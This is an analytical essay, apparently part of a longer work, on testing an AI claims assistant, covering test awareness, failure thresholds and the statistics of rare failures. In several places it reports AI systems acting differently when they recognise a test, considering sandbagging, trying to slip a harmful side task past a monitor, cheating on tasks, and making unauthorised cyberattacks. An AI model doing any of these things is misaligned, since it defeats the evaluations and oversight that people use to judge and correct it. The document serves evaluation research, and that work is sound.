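If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its scores for accuracy and social bias become doubtful along with its score for honesty. Let q be the share of test cases that the model recognises, v its failure rate on those cases, and u its failure rate on the rest. If the other premises hold, u is also its failure rate in use. Then:

measured failure rate = q × v + (1 − q) × u

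Suppose the claims assistant fails in 1% of test cases, and suppose it never fails when it recognises a test. Its failure rate in use depends heavily on how many cases it recognised:

| Share of test cases recognised | Failure rate in use |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 95% | 20% |

If the assistant recognised every case as a test, the results would give no information about u. The same arithmetic applies to bias. An assistant might treat the two groups equally whenever it recognised a test. If it recognised 80% of the test cases, a gap of 5 percentage points in use could appear as a gap of 1 point in the test.

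Ordinary error doesn't have this effect. An assistant that misreads certain forms will misread them whether or not it recognises the test, so v equals u and the measured rate is right whatever the value of q. The result can still be misleading if the test contains too few of those forms, but the agency can correct that by adding more. When behaviour does depend on recognising the test, adding more cases that the model recognises only makes a wrong estimate look more precise.

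The argument works only if the model recognises the test and has a reason to act differently. The evidence that models recognise tests is fairly strong, at least for invented scenarios, but the evidence that they have a reason to act differently is weaker. Nobody has shown that a model like Sonnet 5 fails 5% of the time in use and never in tests it recognises, so the lower rows of the table show what a test could miss and are not estimates for any current system.

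An AI system can behave differently in tests without planning to mislead anyone. Training rewards whatever graders score highly, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5's awareness of graders increased during training in the coding tasks where graders were easiest to exploit. An assistant trained this way might search every page of a file when it detects a grader and skim the file when it doesn't, which would make it look more accurate in tests than it is in use.

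A model could also do worse in a test on purpose, for example to hide a dangerous ability. Anthropic describes a version of Sonnet 5 that suspected a biology task was a test and considered giving a deliberately superficial answer, but decided to try properly. The company saw no sign that such behaviour had affected its results.

Consistent deception also takes skill, and Sonnet 5 seems to have little of it. In one test, Anthropic told the model to complete a harmful side task without a monitor detecting it. When the monitor could see the model's reasoning, the model almost never succeeded, because it mentioned the side task in every run even when told not to. This is good evidence that the model isn't practised at concealment, although a model that was good at hiding its abilities could also fail such a test deliberately. Evidence from the model's internal activity is useful here because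 it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

### Building tests from real cases

The most direct remedy is to build test cases from real use. Anthropic does this by continuing a real coding session from some point or by reconstructing one. Mythos 5 showed less awareness of being tested in these scenarios than in any of Anthropic's others, but two of the three measures of awareness were still markedly higher than in real sessions.

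This method depends on having suitable real records. Anthropic has plenty of realistic material from its own internal use for testing whether a model would tamper with its own safeguards or with the training of later models. But it lacks a reliable source of real cases to match its most extreme scenarios. Anthropic also notes that an extreme situation might seem so strange that a model would suspect a test even if the situation were real. The model's awareness of being tested would then matter less, because it would be equally suspicious in use. Without comparable real cases, Anthropic can't tell whether this is so.

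A benefits agency is better placed to run realistic tests because it has thousands of real files. It can replay closed cases with the original documents, scanning faults and system messages, leaving out only the outcome. It should also remove obvious signs of a test, such as a folder called "evaluation" or a hundred claimants with the same date of birth. To check whether the replayed files look real, it can mix them with new claims and ask the assistant afterwards to rate how artificial each file looks. If the replayed files get clearly higher ratings, the agency needs to find out why.

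Another reply to the argument is that earlier predictions have mostly held up. In June 2026 Anthropic was fairly confident in its tests of Mythos 5, partly because its previous models had behaved in use much as testing had suggested. It later found that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during an exercise, which it had not anticipated from its tests. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack, so the incident doesn't invalidate the earlier record. But it shows that a good record on common tasks is weak evidence about rare ones, and Anthropic calls the design of representative tests "an open research problem".

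Monitoring after release can catch some of what the tests miss, because it covers the system's real work. But it can also miss problems if the assistant can tell which files a person will review. The agency should therefore choose files for review at random, after the assistant has finished with them.

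## How much failure is acceptable

Even if the agency measures the failure rate perfectly, it has to decide whether the rate is low enough. It could set a fixed maximum, require the claims assistant to do at least as well as the agency's own caseworkers, or choose whichever option does the least harm overall. It could also set a limit for each group of claimants, or refuse to accept certain failures however rare they are. The same system can pass under one of these rules and fail under another.

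### A fixed rate

The best-known fixed limit comes from aviation, where critical functions such as flight control may fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion flight hours. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes similar limits for AI. A public authority would set the acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions it covers, and testers would then check whether the system fails less often than the limit allows. Levy and Perl compare this to setting a speed limit, which also means accepting some accidents in return for mobility.

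A fixed failure rate gives developers a clear target that nobody can change after seeing the results. But someone has to pick the number, and one borrowed from another field may make no sense. For a benefits office that handles 100,000 claims a year, a limit of one failure per billion claims would allow one failure every 10,000 years. No benefits office comes close to that, so the limit would rule out the assistant and leave claimants with caseworkers who make mistakes every day.

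A single overall limit also allows failures to concentrate in one kind of case, such as files with damaged scans. Levy and Perl address this by dividing the limit into smaller ones for different conditions, weighted by how often each condition occurs. In their example of a car's emergency braking system, the conditions include glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. They don't claim that their method covers fairness.

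Bajaj proposes different limits for different classes of use:

| Class of use | Failures allowed per 1,000 requests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-critical | 1 | Credit decisions, medical triage |
| Customer-facing | 5 | Customer service, claims assistance |
| Internal productivity | 20 | Internal search, document summaries |
| Experimental | 100 | Prototypes |

Serious failures use up these "failure budgets" faster. A critical failure counts as 3 and a low-severity one as 0.5.

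Sorting uses by risk is sensible, but Bajaj gives little support for the specific limits. Bajaj describes the strictest one as "consistent with" the Basel rules on banks' models and with British consumer protection rules, but doesn't derive it from either. The reference for the Basel rules is actually an EU regulation on digital resilience. Bajaj gives no calculation for the other three limits. The table in the worked example also lists a credit system as having used 50% of its budget, when the paper's own formula gives 5%.

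The budgets would also be hard to apply to the claims assistant. Bajaj lists "claims assistance" as customer-facing, but losing a benefit is more like being refused credit. Suppose the agency's caseworkers, without the assistant, wrongly refuse 3% of all claims and wrongly approve another 5%. That is 80 failures per 1,000 claims, so the caseworkers would already exceed either limit many times over. The budgets also count only the failures that somebody notices, so an agency could meet its limit by monitoring less.

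### No worse than present practice

Comparing an AI system with what it would replace avoids setting an impossible standard. But no test can prove that two failure rates are exactly equal, so researchers choose a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest increase in the failure rate they would accept.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, used this approach in a Swedish trial of breast screening. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI system determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them spot cancers.

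The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The margin was 20%, so the system passed if the upper end of that interval was below 1.20. It passed narrowly and would have failed with a 15% margin.

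A 20% increase over the ordinary rate would have meant about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. Health officials might accept that risk because AI support reduced radiologists' workload, but a patient might not. The trial did not require that trade-off. Radiologists caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and they correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

Because the researchers assigned women at random, the trial is good evidence that AI support caused the increase in detection. It also tested the whole system, including how radiologists responded to the software. It can't establish that another product would do as well, or that this one would do as well in a country where only one radiologist reads each scan. Such trials are slow. The last women joined in December 2022 and the results came out in January 2026, so a hospital buying a system now would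 probably get a different version from the one tested.

A rule of "no worse than now" can also let standards slip. If an agency replaces its system three times and each new system fails 20% more often than the last, the final failure rate is 73% higher than the original. The agency should therefore keep comparing new systems with the original practice.

### Choosing the people to compare with

Present practice doesn't set a single standard, because some people perform better than others. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, ask whether a system should match the average person or the best one, and whether it has to do so on every measure. Their example is detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. An AI system that replaced a dermatologist's check-ups would have to outperform dermatologists, but one that only supplemented visits to a general practitioner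 might be useful even if it were less accurate.

A system can be better on one measure and worse on another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study from March 2026, reports that an AI system found 9.3 cancers per 1,000 women, while the first human reader found 7.5. But the system would have called back 6.5% of women for further tests, compared with 5.5% for the human reader. For every 1,000 women, it would have called back ten more and found about two more cancers. Under the study's preset 5% margin, the system still counted as no worse than the human reader at clearing healthy women.

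The choice of people to compare the system with also matters a great deal in the study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, order tests and debate the results. 박 (2026) reports in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that it reached the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very difficult cases from a medical journal. Doctors got 22% right without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches, so the system was nearly four times as accurate as doctors without these aids and 2.3 times as accurate as doctors with them. On a separate set of emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

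The doctors were generalists, and 박 cites TechCrunch's objection that hospitals normally give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. The results are strong evidence that the system diagnoses these written cases better than a generalist working alone, but they don't establish that it would beat those specialists or teams.

In a simulation, researchers can give the system and the doctors identical cases with known answers, and nobody gets hurt if either is wrong. But as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out, this simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. It also can't show how well doctors would do with the system's help, and the British experiment with medical chatbots described earlier found that people can do much worse with a model than the model does alone. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients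 at a Boston hospital.

Tests that use real medical records are somewhat closer to practice. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes an April study, also in *Science*, that included actual cases from an emergency department. An OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, and in one case it correctly suggested that lupus was causing a patient's symptoms. The patients had already been treated, though, so the study can't show whether following the model's advice would have made them healthier.

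### Comparing records from actual use

Driverless cars have outcome data from ordinary use. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compared its record with that of human drivers in the same areas. Over 271 million miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than it would expect from human drivers over the same distance, or about 841 fewer crashes. The reduction ranged from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

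Waymo made this comparison itself and had to make several judgements. For example, it assumed that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and raised the human crash rate to allow for this. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be roughly 75%. Waymo also adjusted for where its cars drive, but could not adjust for the time of day, even though crashes are more common late at night.

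The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group, did its own analysis of an earlier period. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles, very close to Waymo's figure, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. In Austin the rate of such crashes was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

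This kind of evidence covers the whole system under real conditions, and the reduction is far too large to be due to chance. But nobody assigned trips at random to driverless cars and human drivers, so some difference between their trips could explain part of the gap. The results also apply only to the places where the cars drive, which Quartz (2026) describes as pre-mapped urban roads, and Waymo's data include no significant snowfall.

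People disagree about whether the average human driver is the right standard. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard". The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state safety officials, makes the opposite complaint in its statement *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. The association's chief executive says people expect driverless cars to be flawless but quietly accept how many people human drivers kill.

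A rough calculation supports the association. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, and some of those crashes will have been other drivers' fault. If the cars averaged 20 miles an hour, their rate per hour is about 200 times aviation's limit. The rate for human drivers in the same places would be about 4,000 times the limit. Applying the aviation standard to these cars would therefore ban the safer option. Streetsblog's objection is a better argument for continuing to lower the limit than for keeping the cars off the road.

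Waymo decides whether its cars are "safe enough" before releasing each version, using a safety case separate from the comparison. It doesn't treat the comparison as proof that they are.

### The least expected harm

Comparing a system with present practice is harder when the system makes fewer mistakes of one kind and more of another. Suppose that caseworkers alone wrongly refuse 3% of all claims and wrongly approve 5%, while caseworkers using the claims assistant wrongly refuse 2% and wrongly approve 7%. On 100,000 claims a year, using the assistant would lead to 1,000 fewer wrongful refusals and 2,000 more wrongful approvals.

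As with emergency advice, which option is better depends on how the agency weighs the two mistakes. If a wrongful refusal is r times as bad as a wrongful approval, then

harm per 100 claims = r × wrongful refusals + wrongful approvals.

| How bad a wrongful refusal is | Caseworkers alone | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| As bad as a wrongful approval (r = 1) | 8 | 9 |
| Twice as bad (r = 2) | 11 | 11 |
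| Ten times as bad (r = 10) | 35 | 27 |

The assistant does less harm whenever r is above 2, so the agency doesn't need to agree on an exact ratio. If one official thinks a wrongful refusal is five times as bad and another thinks it is twenty times as bad, both should prefer the assistant.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that using a single ratio means weighing something like a patient's death against the efficiency of a health system, which many people find ethically unacceptable. But an agency that refuses to name a ratio still has to decide whether to use the assistant. If it uses the assistant only because of these error rates, it is acting as if r were above 2, without having to defend that view.

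A more practical problem is that the rule only identifies the better of the options being compared. Even with the assistant, 2,000 people a year would wrongly lose a benefit, and an agency might reasonably find that intolerable. Giving caseworkers more time for each file might work better than either option, so the agency should include it in the comparison. The formula also gives every wrongful refusal the same weight, although some claimants have savings and others will miss their rent.

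### When the average improves and one group does worse

An improvement in the average can also leave some people worse off. Suppose caseworkers alone wrongly refuse 3% of claims in both groups. With the assistant, the rate falls to 1.5% in group A but rises to 4% in group B:

| Wrongful refusals a year | Caseworkers alone | With the assistant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (80,000 claims) | 2,400 | 1,200 | −1,200 |
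| Group B (20,000 claims) | 600 | 800 | +200 |
| Total | 3,000 | 2,000 | −1,000 |

The case for accepting this result is that each wrongful refusal harms someone, and there would be 1,000 fewer refusals of this kind with the assistant. Rejecting it would spare 200 people in group B from wrongful refusal, but 1,200 people in group A would lose money they were owed. Counting only refusals, the harm to group B would cancel out the benefit to group A only if a wrongful refusal were six times as bad for someone in group B as for someone in group A. That is possible if group B is much poorer, but it is a large assumption.

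The case for rejecting it is that the agency would be harming group B to benefit group A. The two groups faced the same risk before, and now group B's would be more than two and a half times group A's. Group B's members didn't agree to this and get nothing in return. If the same people also do worse under the systems that banks, landlords and employers use, the harms add up, and no single agency's average would show the total. Anti-discrimination law may also forbid the result.

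The agency could prevent this by setting a maximum rate of wrongful refusals for every group, such as 3%. The assistant in its present form would fail that standard, but group A could still benefit from a better version. A rule that only restricts the gap between groups, as the four-fifths rule does for hiring, would allow the agency to comply by treating group A worse.

The agency may also be able to avoid the choice. If group B's extra refusals come from unfamiliar medical forms, the agency can send every file containing such a form to a caseworker, whichever group the claimant belongs to. If this brought group B's rate back to 3% and left group A's at 1.5%, the overall rate would be 1.8%, better than the assistant achieves on its own. I would accept the harm to group B only if the agency had seriously looked for a remedy like this and found none. Even then the case would be weak, because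 the agency could use the money it saves to check group B's refusals by hand.

### Failures to forbid outright

Some failures seem too serious to accept even rarely, but no test can show that a failure will never happen. Requiring zero failures could also rule out a system that fails in this way less often than people do.

A ban works better when it applies to something the agency can control directly. The agency can't guarantee that a model will never invent a tribunal ruling, but it can forbid any letter from going out until software has found each cited ruling in an official database. Bajaj recommends a check like this for legal filings, because even a model that invents one citation in 1,000 will keep producing false ones. The agency could also deny the assistant permission to delete documents, which is much more reliable than instructing it not to.

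### Whether deception needs a stricter limit

There is an obvious case for banning deceptive behaviour, or at least for setting a lower limit on it than on honest error. The argument against is that a claimant who wrongly loses a benefit loses the same amount of money whether the cause was deception or honest error. Suppose that, out of 100,000 claims a year, one assistant wrongly refuses 2% through honest error and a further 0.1% through deception, while a rival wrongly refuses 4%, all through honest error. Banning deception would mean choosing the rival, and 1,900 more people a year would wrongly lose their benefit.

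A very low limit may also be impossible to enforce. In the tests of deception described earlier, the model that labelled the results disagreed with human volunteers 3% of the time, so nobody could use such labels to check a limit of 0.1%. A developer facing a ban would have a strong reason to classify every doubtful case as hallucination rather than deception.

Deceptive errors are harder to catch than honest ones. If caseworkers correct 80% of honest errors but only 20% of deceptive ones, each deceptive error is four times as likely to reach a claimant. The agency could measure both correction rates by planting errors, then weight deceptive errors accordingly. That weight would be easier to defend than a penalty based on disgust.

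A low measured rate of deception is also less reassuring than a low rate of honest error. Levy and Perl's method models failures as random accidents, but deception depends on incentives, and deception can make the system's other test scores unreliable.

I think these reasons justify a stricter limit, mainly because deception undermines the evidence for everything else. But exceeding the limit should lead to an investigation before it leads to a ban. After one confirmed case, the agency should stop relying on the assistant's own reports until it knows the cause. If the cause is a daily target that the agency can remove, the assistant may still be the better choice.

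### What delay costs

Delaying a system that is better than current practice also harms people. Waymo estimated in an earlier update that its cars, then driving over 4 million miles a week, were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, a one-year pause would lead to about 45 more such crashes, assuming that human drivers replaced the cars. The people hurt in them would be easier to overlook than people hit by driverless cars, because nobody could identify who would have been spared.

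A delay can still be worthwhile if the agency uses it to improve the system. Suppose fixing the problem with group B's forms takes six months. Keeping the assistant out of use until then would cause about 500 more wrongful refusals overall, 600 more in group A and 100 fewer in group B. The fix would then prevent 200 a year. Judged only by total refusals, the delay would take two and a half years to make up for the extra refusals, assuming the agency would never have made the fix after deployment. If the agency could have deployed the assistant while working on the fix, the delay would benefit only group B. Sending the difficult forms to caseworkers from the first day would be better than either option.

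The argument from delay also depends on knowing that the system is better. Microsoft's simulated cases are a good reason to start a hospital study quickly, but they aren't enough to calculate how many patients die for each month of waiting. The argument is most persuasive when the evidence comes from actual use, as it does for Waymo, and the proposal is to expand that use to similar places.

### Who is entitled to choose

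Every threshold involves a judgement about whose losses matter and how much, which raises the question of who should make it. The EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect official standards to leave the main choices to the companies that provide the systems. They accept that no single threshold could suit every use, but they want companies to make these choices deliberately, with attention to disagreement, and to document them so that regulators and auditors can challenge them.

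Levy and Perl would take the decision away from developers by requiring a public authority to state the acceptable failure rate before anyone tests the system. The people affected must be able to contest that rate. Levy and Perl leave open how the authority should choose it, and in their braking example the regulator and the developer set the boundaries together. Bajaj gives the choice to a company's legal, compliance, product and engineering teams, who should settle it before they pick a model. The teams would then at least discuss the question openly, but they all work for the company that wants to use the system.

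Developers know the most about how a system fails, and regulators can be slow or lack the expertise to set a sensible limit on errors. These are good reasons to have developers supply the error rates and explain what lowering them would require, but not to let them decide how many wrongful refusals a claimant should put up with.

The benefits agency isn't neutral either, because wrongful approvals come out of its budget and wrongful refusals save it money. This gives it a reason to set r too low. Claimants have the opposite incentive, and taxpayers have a legitimate interest in both kinds of error. For a public benefit, then, the legislature or an independent regulator is better placed to set the ratio and the maximum rate for each group, after hearing from claimants. An elected body might still neglect group B, which makes only a fifth of the claims, so people in that group also need a way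 to challenge the limits before the agency starts using the assistant.

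## How much testing a threshold needs

The lower the maximum failure rate allowed for a system, the more test cases a tester needs to show that the system stays below it. For rare failures, the number soon exceeds what most organisations can manage.

### What a clean result rules out

A clean result is a test in which no failure was observed. It doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, because a system that fails now and then can get through a short test by luck. If the failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out every rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is

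upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For the claims assistant, this gives:

| Clean trials | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures in 100,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 4,900 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

An assistant that handles 300 test files perfectly could still fail 1,000 times a year. Showing that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 test files without a failure. If an expert needs ten minutes to establish the right outcome for each file, preparing the test takes 5,000 hours.

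The limit is much weaker for a small group. A random sample of 300 files will include only about 60 from group B, so the assistant could still fail on almost 5% of that group's claims, or nearly 1,000 a year. Lowering the limit to 1% for group B takes 300 files from that group. A random sample would need about 1,500 files to include that many, so picking extra files from group B requires less testing.

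The tester also has to fix the number of trials in advance and report every test. A system with a 1% failure rate has only a 5% chance of processing 300 files without a failure. If a developer runs 20 such tests on different files, the chance that at least one has no failures is 63%.

### When a test finds failures

A test that allows no failures can reject a good system. If the assistant's true failure rate is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, it will process 300 files without a failure only 22% of the time. A larger test can allow some failures. With about 1,950 files and a limit of 12 failures, the same assistant would pass about four times in five, while one with a 1% failure rate would pass only one time in twenty.

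Comparing two systems takes even more test cases. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

When a test does find failures, the tester can put an interval around the measured rate. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the count behind one of the AI Security Institute's figures: GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

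rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate)/n),

which gives 14.1% ± 3.1 points, or 11.0% to 17.2%. For Claude Mythos Preview, at 7.8%, the interval runs from 5.4% to 10.2%. The two intervals don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. But GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 12.6% is well inside GPT-5.4's interval, and nobody should rank those two on this evidence. All of this assumes that the runs were independent and that the institute's monitor caught every case of cheating.

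### How far a result should shift the odds

The agency needs more than an upper limit to decide whether to release the assistant. It also has to consider how likely a bad system was before testing and how much harm a wrong release would do. Kaur's method accounts for both.

It compares a higher failure rate, which would be unacceptable, with a lower one, which would be acceptable. A clean result is more likely at the lower rate, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much:

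likelihood ratio = ((1 − higher rate)/(1 − lower rate))^n.

The new odds that the system has the higher rate are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. Suppose the agency thinks the assistant is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1% or 0.5%. After 300 clean trials the ratio is 0.22, so the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 18%. It is still that high, even though the same trials put the 95% upper limit at 1%, because a clean result would have been fairly lucky at 0.5% too.

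Whether 18% is low enough depends on the costs. If a wrong release costs L times as much as a needless delay, releasing the system makes sense once the odds of the higher rate are down to 1/L. Kaur works through the case of a regulator who considers a wrong release 100 times as costly as a delay and starts from even odds. The ratio then has to fall to 0.01:

| Higher rate | Lower rate | Clean trials needed |
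|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 92,097 |

These numbers are about three times those from the simple bound, partly because the standard is stricter and partly because it is hard to tell a bad system from one that is only twice as good. In the first row, 459 trials would be enough if the alternative were a system that never failed.

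The number of clean trials needed depends heavily on the starting odds. A developer who began 99% sure that the system had the lower rate would need only two to satisfy the same rule. That is a good reason not to let the developer choose the starting odds. Kaur wants testers to publish them, along with the assumed costs, whenever they report a clean result.

Kaur treats 100,000 independent trials as a practical maximum. The regulator in the example would need 921,028 trials for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. For failures that rare, Kaur advises relying on other kinds of evidence rather than asking for bigger benchmarks.

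But Kaur also rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to catch common failures. A model that failed on 1% of requests would have only a 0.5% chance of completing it without a failure. For a model that failed once in 1,000 requests, the chance would be 59%, and none of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed is large enough to bring that below 5%.

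### Tests that separate good systems from bad ones

The numbers above are so large because an ordinary test case rarely provokes a failure, even in a bad system. A test aimed at a particular fault can provide much more evidence per trial.

In an example with invented rates, Kaur supposes that a team of experts who adapt their attacks as they learn would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would then reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 9, and two would reduce them by a factor of 81. If an unsafe model fails once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one half as often, the model would have to pass about 4,400 fixed prompts without a failure to reduce the odds as much as one failed campaign does.

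How much a failed campaign tells us depends on the gap between its success rates against unsafe and acceptable models. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failures in a row would shift the odds less than a single failure of the first kind of campaign, even though the two sound equally powerful. Readers therefore need to know how often a developer's attackers succeed against acceptable models, not only that they usually succeed against weak ones.

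Each campaign also counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, counting them as a hundred trials would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

To measure the first success rate, testers need a system they know has the fault. The agency could build a version of the claims assistant that sometimes denies having found a certificate, then see how often its testers catch the false denials. It would also run the test on a version it has good reason to trust, to measure how often the test raises a false alarm. The estimated rate of catching the fault will be too high if the real assistant detects the test and suppresses the fault but the deliberately faulty version does not.

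### What breaks the arithmetic

All these formulas assume independent trials, and running the same case again doesn't provide one. If a tester runs each case m times, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same case, a rough correction is

effective trials = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Suppose the agency's 300 clean trials were 30 files run ten times each. If the correlation between runs of the same file were 0.5, the trials would provide only as much information as about 55 independent ones, and the upper limit would rise from 1% to more than 5%. If each file always gave the same result, they would count as only 30 trials, and the limit would be almost 10%. The same correction would widen the interval for GPT-5.4. If the 475 runs were, say, 95 tasks attempted five times each, with a correlation of 0.3 between attempts at the same task, the interval would run from 9.5% to 18.7%.

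Developers rarely publish enough to make this correction. Kaur looked at nine of their reports and found only one result with exact counts of failures and trials. It comes from Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which found harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't work out how often a user would have received one.

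Repeated runs are still useful for finding intermittent faults. If the assistant misreads a particular file 5% of the time, three runs will usually all be correct. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested several models on 90 risky prompts, running each prompt three times and then 100 times. Two small models, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, scored 0.978 and 0.989 with three runs per prompt. With 100 runs, they failed 19.5% and 7.8% of the time, a 2.5-fold difference between them.

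More runs can't be the whole explanation, because they make an average more precise without moving it in a particular direction. Under the long test's labels, Gemma would have scored about 0.88 in the short test. The tests probably also differed in some other way, perhaps in the marking. The comparison also depends on what counts as a failure. Broadwater counted incoherent answers as failures, and GPT-OSS produced them fairly often while Gemma never did. If only harmful answers are counted, Gemma failed 4.3 times as often as GPT-OSS.

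Broadwater estimates that 50 runs of 225 prompts cost only about $0.95 per model, compared with $0.06 for three runs. But running the same 90 prompts 100 times gives little information about how a model handles other prompts. Even if the model never failed on those 90, about 3% of similar prompts could still make it fail.

Grading errors can affect the result more than chance does. If a monitor catches 80% of failures, 300 trials with no detected failures are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 1.25%, instead of 1%. If the monitor caught the same share of GPT-5.4's cheating, the model's true cheating rate would be 17.6%, above the top of the first interval. AISI checked for missed cases by testing its monitor on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. In a separate review of old test records, NIST had people check each successful cheat that its software flagged. This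 removes false alarms but doesn't recover the cases the software missed.

False alarms make a system look less reliable than it is. If a grader wrongly fails 1% of good answers, even a perfect system has only a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials. People therefore need to check the apparent failures, as well as a sample of the apparent successes.

A bound also applies only to the instructions used in the test. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% of runs with the ordinary instructions to 8.5% with the strictest, which listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. Four models, though, cheated more under the stricter instructions. One model never cheated in its 23 runs under the ordinary instructions, but that result is consistent with a true rate as high as 12%.

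New kinds of input can invalidate a bound just as easily. Suppose 5% of next year's claims arrive on a new form that wasn't in the test. Three hundred trials without a failure on the old forms don't limit the failure rate on the new one, so the overall failure rate could in theory be almost 6%.

An updated model needs a new test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. A limit established for either older model would have been a poor guide to the newer one.

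The agency can run both versions of its assistant on the same files. If 3,000 recommendations all stay the same, the update has probably changed fewer than 0.1% of recommendations on such files, and nobody has to mark the answers again.

One failure in use may also make others more likely. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied AI agents that could see one another's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Labelling a cheat as rejected didn't stop most agents from copying it. If copies of the claims assistant could read each other's past decisions, a test of one copy working alone might badly underestimate the failure rate. Failures would also tend to come in clusters, so an agency that expected ten a month might get none for a year and then hundreds in a week.

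### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A count of failures treats all successes alike, although some come much closer to failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used these near misses to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test.

A model's answer to the same input can vary between runs, so the researchers estimated the probability of a bad answer for each input. They did this either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model was to write a particular answer. They then looked at how this probability rose among the riskiest inputs.

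The method converts the probability p of a bad answer into a score, −log(−log p). The highest score tends to rise by a fixed amount each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. The researchers fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to larger numbers of inputs. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, gives some reason to expect a straight line.

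Here is a simplified invented example for the claims assistant, based on a test of 1,000 files:

| Riskiest file among | Chance of a false report on that file | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 files | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 files | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 files | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 files | 1 in 60 | forecast |

The measured chances of a false report are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so the exponent shrank by a third. The forecast shrinks it by another third at each step, to about −2.7 and then −1.8. The test would almost certainly have produced no false reports, but under this forecast a year's claims will probably include a file with a much higher chance of one than any file in the test.

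Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models that are now old. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test size and forecast size, 72% of forecasts were that close. Some of the others missed by a lot, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, though most of the probabilities were tiny.

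The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest, were too low 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose actions such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. Those forecasts were more accurate but covered only multiple-choice questions.

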